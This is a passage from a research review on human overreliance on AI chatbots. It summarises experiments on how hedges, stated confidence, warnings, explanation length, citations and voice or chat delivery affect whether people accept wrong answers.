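If people treat a hedge as a speaker's report on what she knows, the same hedge should affect them differently depending on who seems to be speaking. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a study by a partly different team, tested this with a similar game in three experiments with 50 people each. Participants again saw only the opening words of each reply. Each participant dealt with more than one AI agent, so the researchers could compare how the same person treated different agents.

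In the first experiment, two agents used the same expressions of certainty and doubt, but one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" Greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% on average and of its competence by 8%. They raised reliance by only 1.7%, a statistically significant change, and the most effective greeting raised it by 2.9%.

The differences between participants were much larger. People who thought the greeting agent was more competent relied on it more, and reliance varied by 30% between groups with different views of its competence. This fits the authority account, but participants rated the agents after the game, and someone who had relied on an agent may have concluded that it must be competent. The greetings made the agent seem slightly more competent, which doesn't fit Sundar's expectation that human-like features would make a machine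 seem less authoritative.

The second experiment tested medium-strength wording, such as "I believe it's" and "Likely it's". Two agents each used 20 such expressions. One agent also used ten expressions of strong certainty, and the other used ten expressions of doubt. People relied on the medium-strength wording significantly less when it came from the agent that was usually certain. "I believe it's four" sounds less confident from someone who normally says "I'm certain" than from someone who normally says "It could be". In the earlier game with Marvin, too, some participants relied on medium-strength wording and others didn't.

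The third experiment varied the subject of the questions. People relied on the agent about 10% more when questions involved calculation, even when its wording was equally confident. They may have assumed that computers are good at arithmetic.

"I believe it's" is equally easy to read whichever agent uses it, so ease of reading can't explain these differences. The authority account can, because it predicts that people judge the speaker as well as the words. But the differences could also arise if readers simply infer how likely an answer is to be right from how the speaker usually talks, without seeing the speaker as an authority.

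If the authority account is right, a first-person hedge should also lower reliance more than an impersonal one such as "It isn't clear". Kim and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds in a medical setting in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. According to *REL-A.I.*, they found that people relied less on answers when the hedge used a personal pronoun than when it didn't. This fits the prediction but doesn't rule out plain inference, because an expression of personal doubt is also a clearer sign that this particular answer may be wrong. A designer who replaces "I'm not sure" with a more formal phrase may unintentionally weaken the hedge.

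### A stated probability

A chatbot can also state its confidence as a number. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), Sun, Li and colleagues asked people ten yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning about facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. After each question, participants gave the probability that their answer was right. They could then revise both, with either no help, a language model's answer (from GPT-4o, GPT-o1 or Llama 3.1), or the model's answer and its stated probability of being right. The payment scheme rewarded honest reports of confidence. The analysis covers 1,161 people.

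| What people saw before revising | Accuracy, before → after | Confidence, before → after | Overconfidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 4.0 points |
| The model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 8.7 points |
| The model's answer and its stated probability | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 14.6 points |

After adjusting for changes in the group that saw nothing new, the model's answer alone increased overconfidence by 4.2 points, and the answer with its probability increased it by 7.6 points. Adding the probability made people significantly more overconfident but not significantly more accurate.

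On the questions in this study, the three models gave average probabilities of 85% to 96% that their answers were right, but only 62% to 81% of the answers were. When a model's stated confidence was between 80% and 90%, its answers were right only about half the time. Seeing such an answer with its probability didn't make people more accurate, and it increased their overconfidence by 16 points, compared with 13 points when they saw only the answer. Perhaps most people don't read 85% as a hedge, even if it is low for that model.

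Two of the accounts could explain why the number raised confidence. People may have believed the model's report about itself, as they would believe an expert who said she was 95% sure. Or they may have anchored on the number, because they saw it just before choosing a percentage of their own. To separate these explanations, researchers could show some people a percentage that was obviously unrelated to the answer, such as one from a random number generator. If their confidence still moved towards it, that would show anchoring. The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of polished wording, because the models answered only "Yes" or "No".

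### Confidence labels below an answer

In *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues tested labels on a much larger scale, with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each person studied a screenshot of one conversation for at least 30 seconds. In the conversation, a chatbot explained how to look after a snake plant, worked out the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of a drug for high blood pressure. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day.

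For most participants, the screenshot also included a sign of high or low confidence. This was a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording in the answer itself, such as "Plant experts agree" or a remark that few sources gave the same instructions. People then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Among people who saw a sign of confidence | Average rating of accuracy |
|---|---|
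| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Right answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |

The sign of confidence affected the ratings as much as whether the answer was true. Its effect didn't reliably differ between right and wrong answers, so low confidence lowered belief in both. This is to be expected because the researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, and readers couldn't tell when the sign was accurate.

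But 0.15 points on a five-point scale is only about a sixth of a standard deviation, and people rated even answers with a sign of low confidence above the midpoint. Marvin's players responded far more strongly and nearly always refused to rely on a hedged opening. Warren and colleagues' participants could read a whole answer and judge it for themselves, and they saw only one example, so they couldn't compare a confident answer with a doubtful one. The study also measured only what people believed, not whether they would have accepted a wrong dose, and Warren and colleagues suggest that the lack of a decision may have kept the effects small.

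People may also disagree about what "confidence" means. The researchers interviewed eight AI users, and most defined it differently. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, others thought it was the share of the answer that came from its source, and one assumed that a confident chatbot had already checked its work. Someone with that last belief has a reason to check less after seeing "85%". In the same team's survey of 1,000 users, asking for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to verify answers, well behind looking up information online.

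After participants had rated the answer, the researchers told them whether it was right. Among people who had seen a wrong answer, trust fell further if the chatbot had claimed high confidence. In the witness experiments, too, a confident witness lost more credibility than an unconfident one once people learned of a mistake. The difference was small for the chatbot. Averaged over right and wrong answers, the change in trust differed by about 0.15 points between high and low confidence, compared with about 1.9 points between right and wrong answers. A confident mistake may reduce trust in a chatbot slightly more than an unconfident one, but only among the few users who find out that it was a mistake.

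### Warnings that apply to every answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson compared a general warning with two other ways of making people less ready to accept an answer. About 400 people each answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They first answered on their own, then saw advice written by GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was wrong about half the time, and people could earn a small bonus for being right.

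One group saw GPT-4o's advice unchanged. For a second group, the researchers added the same reminder to every answer, telling readers to verify the information. For a third, they highlighted in red or pink the words the model had generated with low confidence. The last group got an argument or part of a calculation without the final answer, so they had to work out the chatbot's recommendation themselves.

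For the logic questions, the table shows how often people switched to the chatbot's answer when their own first answer was different.

| Logic questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a general warning | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

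The general warning was the only change that reliably improved the ratio between accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice. Highlighting words and leaving out the final answer each made people accept less wrong advice, but apparently less right advice as well. Neither drop in accepting right advice was statistically significant, but both are what one would expect if people had simply become more doubtful.

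It is surprising that the warning did better than the highlighting, because the warning was identical on right and wrong advice. It could have helped only by making people think harder about the argument. Yet people who saw the warning spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't, and people in the other two groups took longer without a clearer benefit. The result was also barely significant (p = 0.04), and it was one of 36 comparisons across the two tasks, of which one or two would reach that level by chance alone. It rests on just two logic questions, so it needs at least a replication with more questions.

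When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, the warning made them move less towards the chatbot's estimate but didn't make them better at telling good estimates from bad ones. A reader can check a logical argument by going through it again, but can't count the hidden beans in a photograph. If warnings work by prompting people to check, they should help only where checking is possible, as the effort account predicts. The difference between the two tasks fits this prediction, though it is a single comparison.

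Bo and colleagues highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. Like a hedge, highlighting marks particular places in an answer, but a model can be unsure which word to use without being unsure of the fact. Red on a harmless adjective doesn't tell the reader whether the conclusion is right. On the jar task, highlighting reduced how often people completely adopted good advice, from 47% with plain advice to 30%, and lowered their ratings of the chatbot's accuracy and helpfulness.

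On the logic questions in this experiment, people's confidence also rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Among people who switched to the chatbot's answer, only those who saw the general warning gained less confidence from wrong advice than from right advice. Better-placed doubt would help people know which answers to check again.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (November 2026), Zhou, Tu and colleagues gave 500 people different amounts of information about the risks of using chatbots for health questions. The comparison group saw only "AI can make mistakes" below a simulated chat. The other groups first read cards that each described a risk, with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some cards covered general risks and others covered health risks, and some groups also read how chatbots work. Everyone then saw the same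 five health conversations.

The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health lowered it more than general ones. But they didn't raise people's confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot, which was 3.97 in the comparison group and 3.85 in the other groups. Explaining how chatbots work made no significant difference to trust or confidence.

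This is good evidence that detailed warnings can change attitudes, but not that they reduce overreliance, because the researchers didn't ask anyone to accept or reject an answer. Lower trust might make people check answers more, but it might also make them ignore good advice or go elsewhere. The groups with cards became less inclined to use a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but no less inclined to use one for company when lonely. Every group saw some warning, so the experiment can't show whether the familiar line about mistakes has any effect.

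### Whether unhedged text just feels smoother

People who favour the processing fluency account could reply that a hedge makes an answer harder to take in. "I'm not sure, but I think it's four" delays the answer, and the reader has to keep both a claim and a doubt in mind. Readers might mistake this slight difficulty for a sign that the claim is false, in which case the hedge would lower trust partly by making the answer harder to process.

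Several of the results above make it unlikely that hedges work mainly by making sentences harder to read. Expressions of certainty also delay the answer. "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" has five words and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" has six, compared with two for "It's Nouakchott". If the extra words lowered belief, Marvin's players should have relied less on answers that expressed certainty than on plain ones. They relied on both nearly 90% of the time, though with 25 people and rates so close to the maximum, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

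Another problem is that people relied on the same medium-strength phrase more or less often depending on which agent used it. Some of the labels that Warren and colleagues tested appeared below the answer and left its text unchanged, yet a low-confidence label still lowered belief. The four ways of showing confidence, only one of which changed the wording, did not reliably differ in their effect on how accurate people thought the answers were.

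However, the size of the effects can't show whether they come from the meaning of the wording or from how easy it is to read, because a small effect of either kind would look the same in the ratings. The low-confidence signs lowered ratings by about a sixth of a standard deviation, close to the 0.13 that Reber and Schwarz found for easy-to-read colours. None of the experiments on hedging measured how easy people found the answers to read, so they can't rule out a minor contribution from ease.

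An experiment could test whether a hedge lowers belief because it expresses doubt or because it makes the answer longer. People who don't know biology would see one of three wrong answers to a question about DNA: "It's four", "I'm not sure, but I think it's four", or "To answer your question about DNA, it's four". The last two are both eight words long, but only the first of them expresses doubt. Participants would rate how easy the answer was to read and how likely it was to be true. If extra words alone lower belief, participants should believe both longer answers less than the short one. If they respond to what the hedge means, they should believe only the hedged answer less.

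A second version could tell some participants that a program had inserted the hedges at random. Participants who treat hedges as information about the answer should then ignore them. Those who doubted the answer only because the hedges made it read less smoothly might keep doubting it, as people kept distrusting eBay sellers with awkward usernames after the researchers warned them that the names meant nothing.

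## Experiments that vary the length of answers and their explanations

Most of a typical chatbot answer consists of reasons, while a hedge takes up only a few words. Someone who asks how many DNA bases encode an amino acid usually gets the number and a paragraph explaining it. If presentation makes people accept wrong answers, that explanation could matter as much as the phrase "I'm sure".

The four accounts predict different effects from longer answers. If people want to save effort, length should discourage them from checking. If they defer to expertise, length should impress them. If they take ease of reading for truth, length should increase reliance only by making the answer easier to take in. If they anchor on the answer, length should increase reliance only by adding reasons that fit it.

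### The same answer at three lengths

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how people judge language model answers of different lengths. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from a large test of school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each model also explained its answers. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Each participant read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right.

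In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. They were overconfident in the multiple-choice answers, and their estimates hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60 in all three groups (guessing would give 0.5). The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers did much better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that readers couldn't get from the explanations.

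For the second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, one for each combination of three confidence levels and three lengths. The versions began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Long explanations had no length limit, short ones used as few words as possible, and the shortest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

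| Median number of words | Long | Short | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 95 | 24 | 9 |

The three groups had 60, 60 and 59 people. Nobody saw the same question twice, and the researchers showed each question about equally often in all nine versions.

They measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. A factor above 10 is strong evidence of a difference, and a factor well below 1 is evidence that there is none.

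People gave "sure" answers the highest probabilities, "somewhat sure" answers lower ones, and "not sure" answers the lowest, with Bayes factors above 100 for both differences in every group. They also believed answers with long explanations more than those with short ones (Bayes factor 25), and answers with short explanations more than those with none (Bayes factor above 100).

The longer explanations didn't help people spot errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data are about four times as probable if length makes no difference to discrimination as if it does. Like polished wording in the 100-answer example, length raised belief without making people better judges.

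Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used simple cues, such as length, to judge accuracy. That may be right, but the long explanations also contained more reasons, so a careful reader who found those reasons sensible would become more confident too. To separate the two possibilities, researchers would have to pad some answers with irrelevant sentences. The effect may also depend on the setting, since a 2026 experiment found no effect of length or readability.

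The hedged versions complicate the comparison further because the models had to explain their uncertainty. In an example about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 first wrote that the carts might move in different directions, then concluded that they would have the same velocity. Extra words like this could lower belief, so the average effect of length may understate the effect of a long explanation that sounds certain.

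### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

With the invented chatbot that hedged mainly on its wrong answers, readers rejected far more wrong answers than right ones. Steyvers and colleagues used their data to estimate how well such hedging could work with real models. They set two probability thresholds for each model. With GPT-3.5, for example, an answer got the "not sure" wording if the model gave it a probability of 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. They then kept only the estimates from people who happened to have seen the wording this rule would have chosen, about a third of the total.

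| | AUC, default explanations | AUC, matched wording | AUC, model's own probabilities | Calibration error, default → matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.751 | 0.264 → 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.746 | 0.291 → 0.225 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.781 | 0.165 → 0.111 |

Matched wording improved discrimination and calibration with all three models. In another experiment with 81 people, the two multiple-choice models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar.

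The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the thresholds that worked best on the same data. Averaged over every pair of thresholds they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still better than 0.589. On the other hand, the participants saw hedges that were unrelated to accuracy. People who used a chatbot with well-placed hedges for weeks might learn to rely on the hedges more, as Marvin's players did.

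Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people judge when to doubt its answers, but it didn't help them answer more accurately. After giving their estimate, people in the multiple-choice groups picked an answer, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so those who rightly doubted the model's answer still had to guess among the other three options. Outside an experiment, they could look the answer up.

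### Reasons for right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured whether people accepted answers, which is different from having them estimate a probability. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and showed them answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants never found out which. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links to real sources, some with both and some with neither.

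The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
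| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages over right and wrong answers. People agreed with wrong answers very often even without an explanation, because the questions had tempting wrong answers that many would have given anyway. The useful comparison is therefore between rows.

Explanations increased people's agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. Final accuracy still rose by 3 points, so accuracy alone does not show the increase in overreliance.

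Participants also rated how well each answer was justified, on a scale from 1 to 7. With an explanation but no sources, right answers scored 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51, so participants found ChatGPT's justifications about equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one.

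Steyvers and colleagues suggest that language models also defend wrong answers in ordinary use, when nobody has asked them to. A model produces its text one piece at a time, so once it has written "yes", the most likely continuation may be a paragraph that supports "yes". They also note that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, so training on human preferences may produce text that is too convincing. They didn't test either conjecture.

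### Convincing explanations of false verdicts

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with evidence that people read for themselves. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. One group had no help, a second saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation. A fourth group saw ChatGPT argue both that the claim was true and that it was false, without a verdict. A fifth saw the paragraphs as well as the verdict and explanation.

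ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The table separates the claims with right verdicts from those with wrong ones, including for the groups that didn't see the verdicts.

| Share of claims judged correctly | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
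| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation judged the claim less accurately than people with no help, and did worse than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed anything unusual. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

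Across all the claims, people judged 74% correctly with the explanations and 73% with the paragraphs, but the explanations took much less time, at 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. The near tie in accuracy depends on how often ChatGPT was right. If people behave as they did in the table, explanations lead to more correct judgements than paragraphs when the verdict is right more than about 70% of the time, and to fewer when it is right less often. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and about 78% with paragraphs, but they would still accept most of the chatbot's remaining errors.

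The experiment has two weaknesses. Each group had only 16 people, and each person saw only about four claims on which ChatGPT was wrong. Every verdict also came with an explanation, so the drop from 49% to 35% could come partly from the bare word "false". Kim and colleagues included answers without explanations and found that most of the agreement with wrong answers occurred even without an explanation.

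### Readers who notice contradictions

If people judged explanations only by length, it wouldn't matter whether the reasons made sense. Kim and colleagues could test this because 3 of the 12 explanations ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For the question about South America, the answer began with "yes" but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which puts just under half of the continent's people in Brazil, not two thirds.

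People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. They rated the contradictory explanations slightly lower as justifications (5.13 versus 5.59). In written comments, 19 participants mentioned contradictions as a reason for rejecting an answer.

So some readers inspect the reasons, but most either missed the contradictions or weren't bothered by them. The 69.7% is also close to the rate for wrong answers with no explanation, which was about 73% across answers with and without sources. The contradictions seem to have done little more than remove the extra persuasion that an explanation brings.

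This comparison is weaker than the others in the experiment because the researchers noticed the contradictions after ChatGPT had written the texts, rather than creating them. All three contradictions belong to particular questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less tempting for other reasons. Researchers could test this by giving some people a consistent explanation of a wrong answer and others a contradictory explanation of the same answer.

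The fact-checking experiment somewhat supports the idea that readers use contradictions. When people reached the right judgement despite a wrong explanation, they most often said that the explanation had contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx.

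### Moral advice with and without reasons

Giving reasons doesn't always make an answer more influential. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before judging, participants read advice that ChatGPT had written for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some saw the recommendation with its argument, and others saw only the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor".

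| Thought that pushing the stranger was right | Advised in favour, with reasons | Advised in favour, no reasons | Advised against, with reasons | Advised against, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| Advice from "a moral advisor" | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, but the researchers detected no effect from adding reasons. With ChatGPT as the adviser, the gap between people advised for and against was 43 points with reasons and 54 without. People still found the advice more plausible when it came with reasons (for ChatGPT, 3.95 compared with 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6).

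Krügel and colleagues think people facing a painful choice welcome any way out, so they take the advice and justify it to themselves afterwards. As evidence, they note that people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than did people who followed identical advice from the moral adviser, even though ChatGPT's followers thought it had less moral authority. But this comparison includes only people who followed the advice, and those who followed an adviser without much authority may have done so because they already found its advice plausible.

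This result is hard to compare with the experiments on facts. A moral dilemma has no agreed right answer, so nobody can say whether following the advice is overreliance. Everyone also already knows the main considerations, one life against five, so people may have learned nothing new from ChatGPT's argument. An explanation of a fact, such as which organ contains more water, does give them new information, which could be why reasons added to the influence of the answer in those experiments but not in this one.

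### More confidence without better judgement

Explanations can raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In a small experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. For example, someone who knows its answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might have to predict its answer to the same question about a sports car. They predicted once, then read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again.

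Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. In some cases an explanation misled people who had been right at first, because they focused on a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up question.

These participants were predicting what a model would do, not judging whether its answer was true, so the result is only indirect evidence about overreliance. They also always saw the explanation second, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the question twice.

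Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they watched 16 people answer questions with the real ChatGPT. Participants first used it in their own way, then tried again with prompts such as a request to explain step by step. They gave the same final answer both times in 44 of 47 tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8. Some said they became more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer or because they had seen more information.

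Confidence and knowledge also changed differently in longer conversations. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations about political issues between 152 people and a chatbot tutor. When a larger share of the chatbot's text was explanation, people's confidence in their understanding rose more. Their knowledge improved only to the extent that their own messages showed active thinking. These are correlations, so people who were already becoming more confident might have prompted the chatbot to explain more.

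### Links and citations

A source can persuade people in two ways. It lets them check the answer, and its mere presence may suggest that somebody already has.

Links to sources reduced overreliance in the experiment with Theta. Adding three links to answers without explanations lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and slightly raised agreement with right answers. Unlike explanations, the links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

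Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click them and 19.5% for people without links. People who clicked spent an average of 2.1 minutes per question, compared with 1.1 for people who didn't. They may have been more careful anyway, so what they read may not explain the whole difference between 37.0% and 24.2%.

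Even after opening a link, people got most of these questions wrong. They may have skimmed the page, or opened one that didn't contain the fact they needed. The researchers had also picked sources that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's links may not be.

Citations can raise trust even when they are useless for checking an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer. The answers were at most three sentences long and had no citations, one or five. For some participants, the links came from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer.

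Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one. Participants checked the citations in only about 10% of the answers that had any, and they rated the answers they checked as less trustworthy. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or become suspicious because of what they found.

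The experiment can't show that random citations cause overreliance, because it measured trust but not whether the answers were correct. Even the relevant citations weren't the sources of the answers. The researchers found them with a search engine after the chatbot had written its text, so a citation didn't mean that the chatbot had consulted the page.

### What the results mean for the four accounts

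People believed a paragraph of 115 words more than a sentence of nine, although the paragraph takes more effort to read. This length effect counts against the simplest version of the processing fluency account.

A defender of the fluency account could reply that conceptual ease matters more than the number of words. On Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory, an explanation could make an answer seem true by supplying ideas that fit it. For example, "The carts have the same velocity" may be easier to understand after a sentence about how they stick together. Conceptual ease could also explain the effect of contradictions, since a text that contradicts itself is harder to understand. But none of these experiments asked people how easy the answers were to understand. Unless researchers measure ease separately, almost any explanation that people believe could count as easy.

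The wish to avoid effort can explain why so many people missed a contradiction that a single division would have exposed. It explains the rise in confidence less well, because participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues raised their estimates even though they weren't deciding whether to check anything. People probably accept long answers partly because they take more effort to check, but something else must raise people's confidence in them.

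Two explanations of that extra belief remain. Under the authority account, length and detail suggest that the author is an expert. Under the other, readers treat the reasons as evidence for the answer. The random citations fit the authority account, because they made answers seem better founded without supporting them. The contradictions fit the second explanation, because readers who noticed them were paying attention to what the reasons said. The two probably apply to different readers, or to the same reader on different questions. Someone who knows nothing about a topic can't judge the reasons and may rely only on how expert the answer looks.

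Treating a person's reasons as evidence is sensible, because people usually find it harder to justify a false claim in detail than a true one. ChatGPT could justify both equally well, so a good-looking explanation was almost no help in judging whether the answer was right. Readers who treat such explanations as evidence make the same mistake as people who interpret a chatbot's confident tone as they would a human adviser's.

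Anchoring best explains the results on moral advice, since a recommendation without reasons moved people as far as one with reasons. But people could also have followed the advice to avoid a hard decision. In the experiments on facts, reasons did make a difference. This result fits both selective accessibility and the idea that readers treat reasons as evidence, and the experiments don't separate the two.

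### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation helps people catch errors when they can test some part of it without much work and that part fails the test if the answer is wrong. In the checking rule, such an explanation reduces the effort of checking and raises the chance that a check finds the error.

| Explanation of a wrong answer | Can the reader test it on the spot? | Does the test expose the error? |
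|---|---|---|
| A highlighted route through a maze | Yes, by following the line | Yes, the route crosses a wall |
| The populations of Brazil and South America | Yes, with one division | Yes, the share is under two thirds |
| The number of combinations that four DNA bases give | Yes, with some arithmetic | No, the arithmetic is correct |
| An invented fact about a baseball manager | No, she has to look it up | Yes, once she finds the real figure |

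In the fact-checking experiment, Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue for a false claim about Joe Torre. It put him third in career wins among managers, but he is fifth. The sentence reads as smoothly as a true one, and a reader who doesn't follow baseball can't see anything wrong with it.

Seeing an argument for each side gives readers something to compare. In the Torre example, the opposing argument put him fifth, so readers could see that one of the two figures had to be wrong. Sometimes ChatGPT gave the same conclusion on both sides, which showed readers that it couldn't argue for the other one. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who saw both sides judged 56% of claims correctly, compared with 35% for those who saw a single explanation. But when the verdict was right, people who saw both sides were less accurate, at 73% compared with 87%. At these rates, showing both sides leads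 to more correct judgements only if the chatbot is wrong more than about 40% of the time.

Links also make answers easier to check, but only for people who open them, and adding an explanation seems to reduce the benefit. Agreement with Theta's wrong answers was 68.2% when people saw only links and 76.9% when they also saw an explanation. In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong was 54% when people saw only the Wikipedia paragraphs and 43% when they also saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, although with 16 people per group the difference could be due to chance. People may feel that they have already read the reasons and don't need the source. Kim and colleagues suggest placing the links above the explanation so that readers see them first, but they didn't test this.

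## Experiments on ease of reading and conversational delivery

Unlike adding an explanation, changing how an answer is delivered can leave its content the same. A chatbot can give the same sentences as a typed reply, a spoken reply or a page of plain text, and it can put the same claim in easier or harder words. If people accept wrong answers because they are easy to understand, making the wording easier or harder should change what people believe. If the cause is instead the sense that someone is talking to them, a conversational format should affect their beliefs even when the words stay the same.

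### The same words as an encyclopedia entry, a chat and a voice

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, kept the wording of answers the same and changed only how people received them. They wrote short, accurate answers to six general-knowledge questions, such as what appendicitis is and how many people died when the Titanic sank, and then made a version of each with two to four errors. Some errors were false facts, and others were contradictions that a reader could spot without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it wouldn't notice them.

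In the first experiment, 556 people in the UK each got three accurate answers and three faulty ones. One group read the answers in screenshots of Wikipedia, another watched videos of ChatGPT typing them out, and a third watched videos of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa speaking them. After each answer, people rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable it was. The second experiment, with 666 people, used four of the questions and removed the brand names for half the participants.

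In both experiments, people found the same answers more credible when a voice assistant spoke them than when they read them in an encyclopedia. Anderl and colleagues conclude that people also found the answers more credible in a typed chat than in the encyclopedia. Removing the brand names made no difference.

To see whether people also got worse at spotting errors, the researchers compared the gap between ratings of accurate and faulty answers across the three formats.

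| Formats compared | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and encyclopedia | Smaller gap with voice (p < 0.001) | Smaller gap with voice (p = 0.008) |
| Typed chat and encyclopedia | No reliable difference (p = 0.21) | Smaller gap with chat (p = 0.03) |
| Voice and typed chat | Smaller gap with voice (p = 0.02) | No reliable difference (p = 0.67) |

People who listened were consistently worse at telling accurate answers from faulty ones than people who read the encyclopedia, probably because a listener can't go back to an earlier sentence to check whether it fits a later one. The evidence that typed chat makes errors harder to notice is weaker, because it comes only from the second experiment. Anderl and colleagues don't mention this difference in their abstract, where they write that people detected errors better in static text than with either kind of conversational agent.

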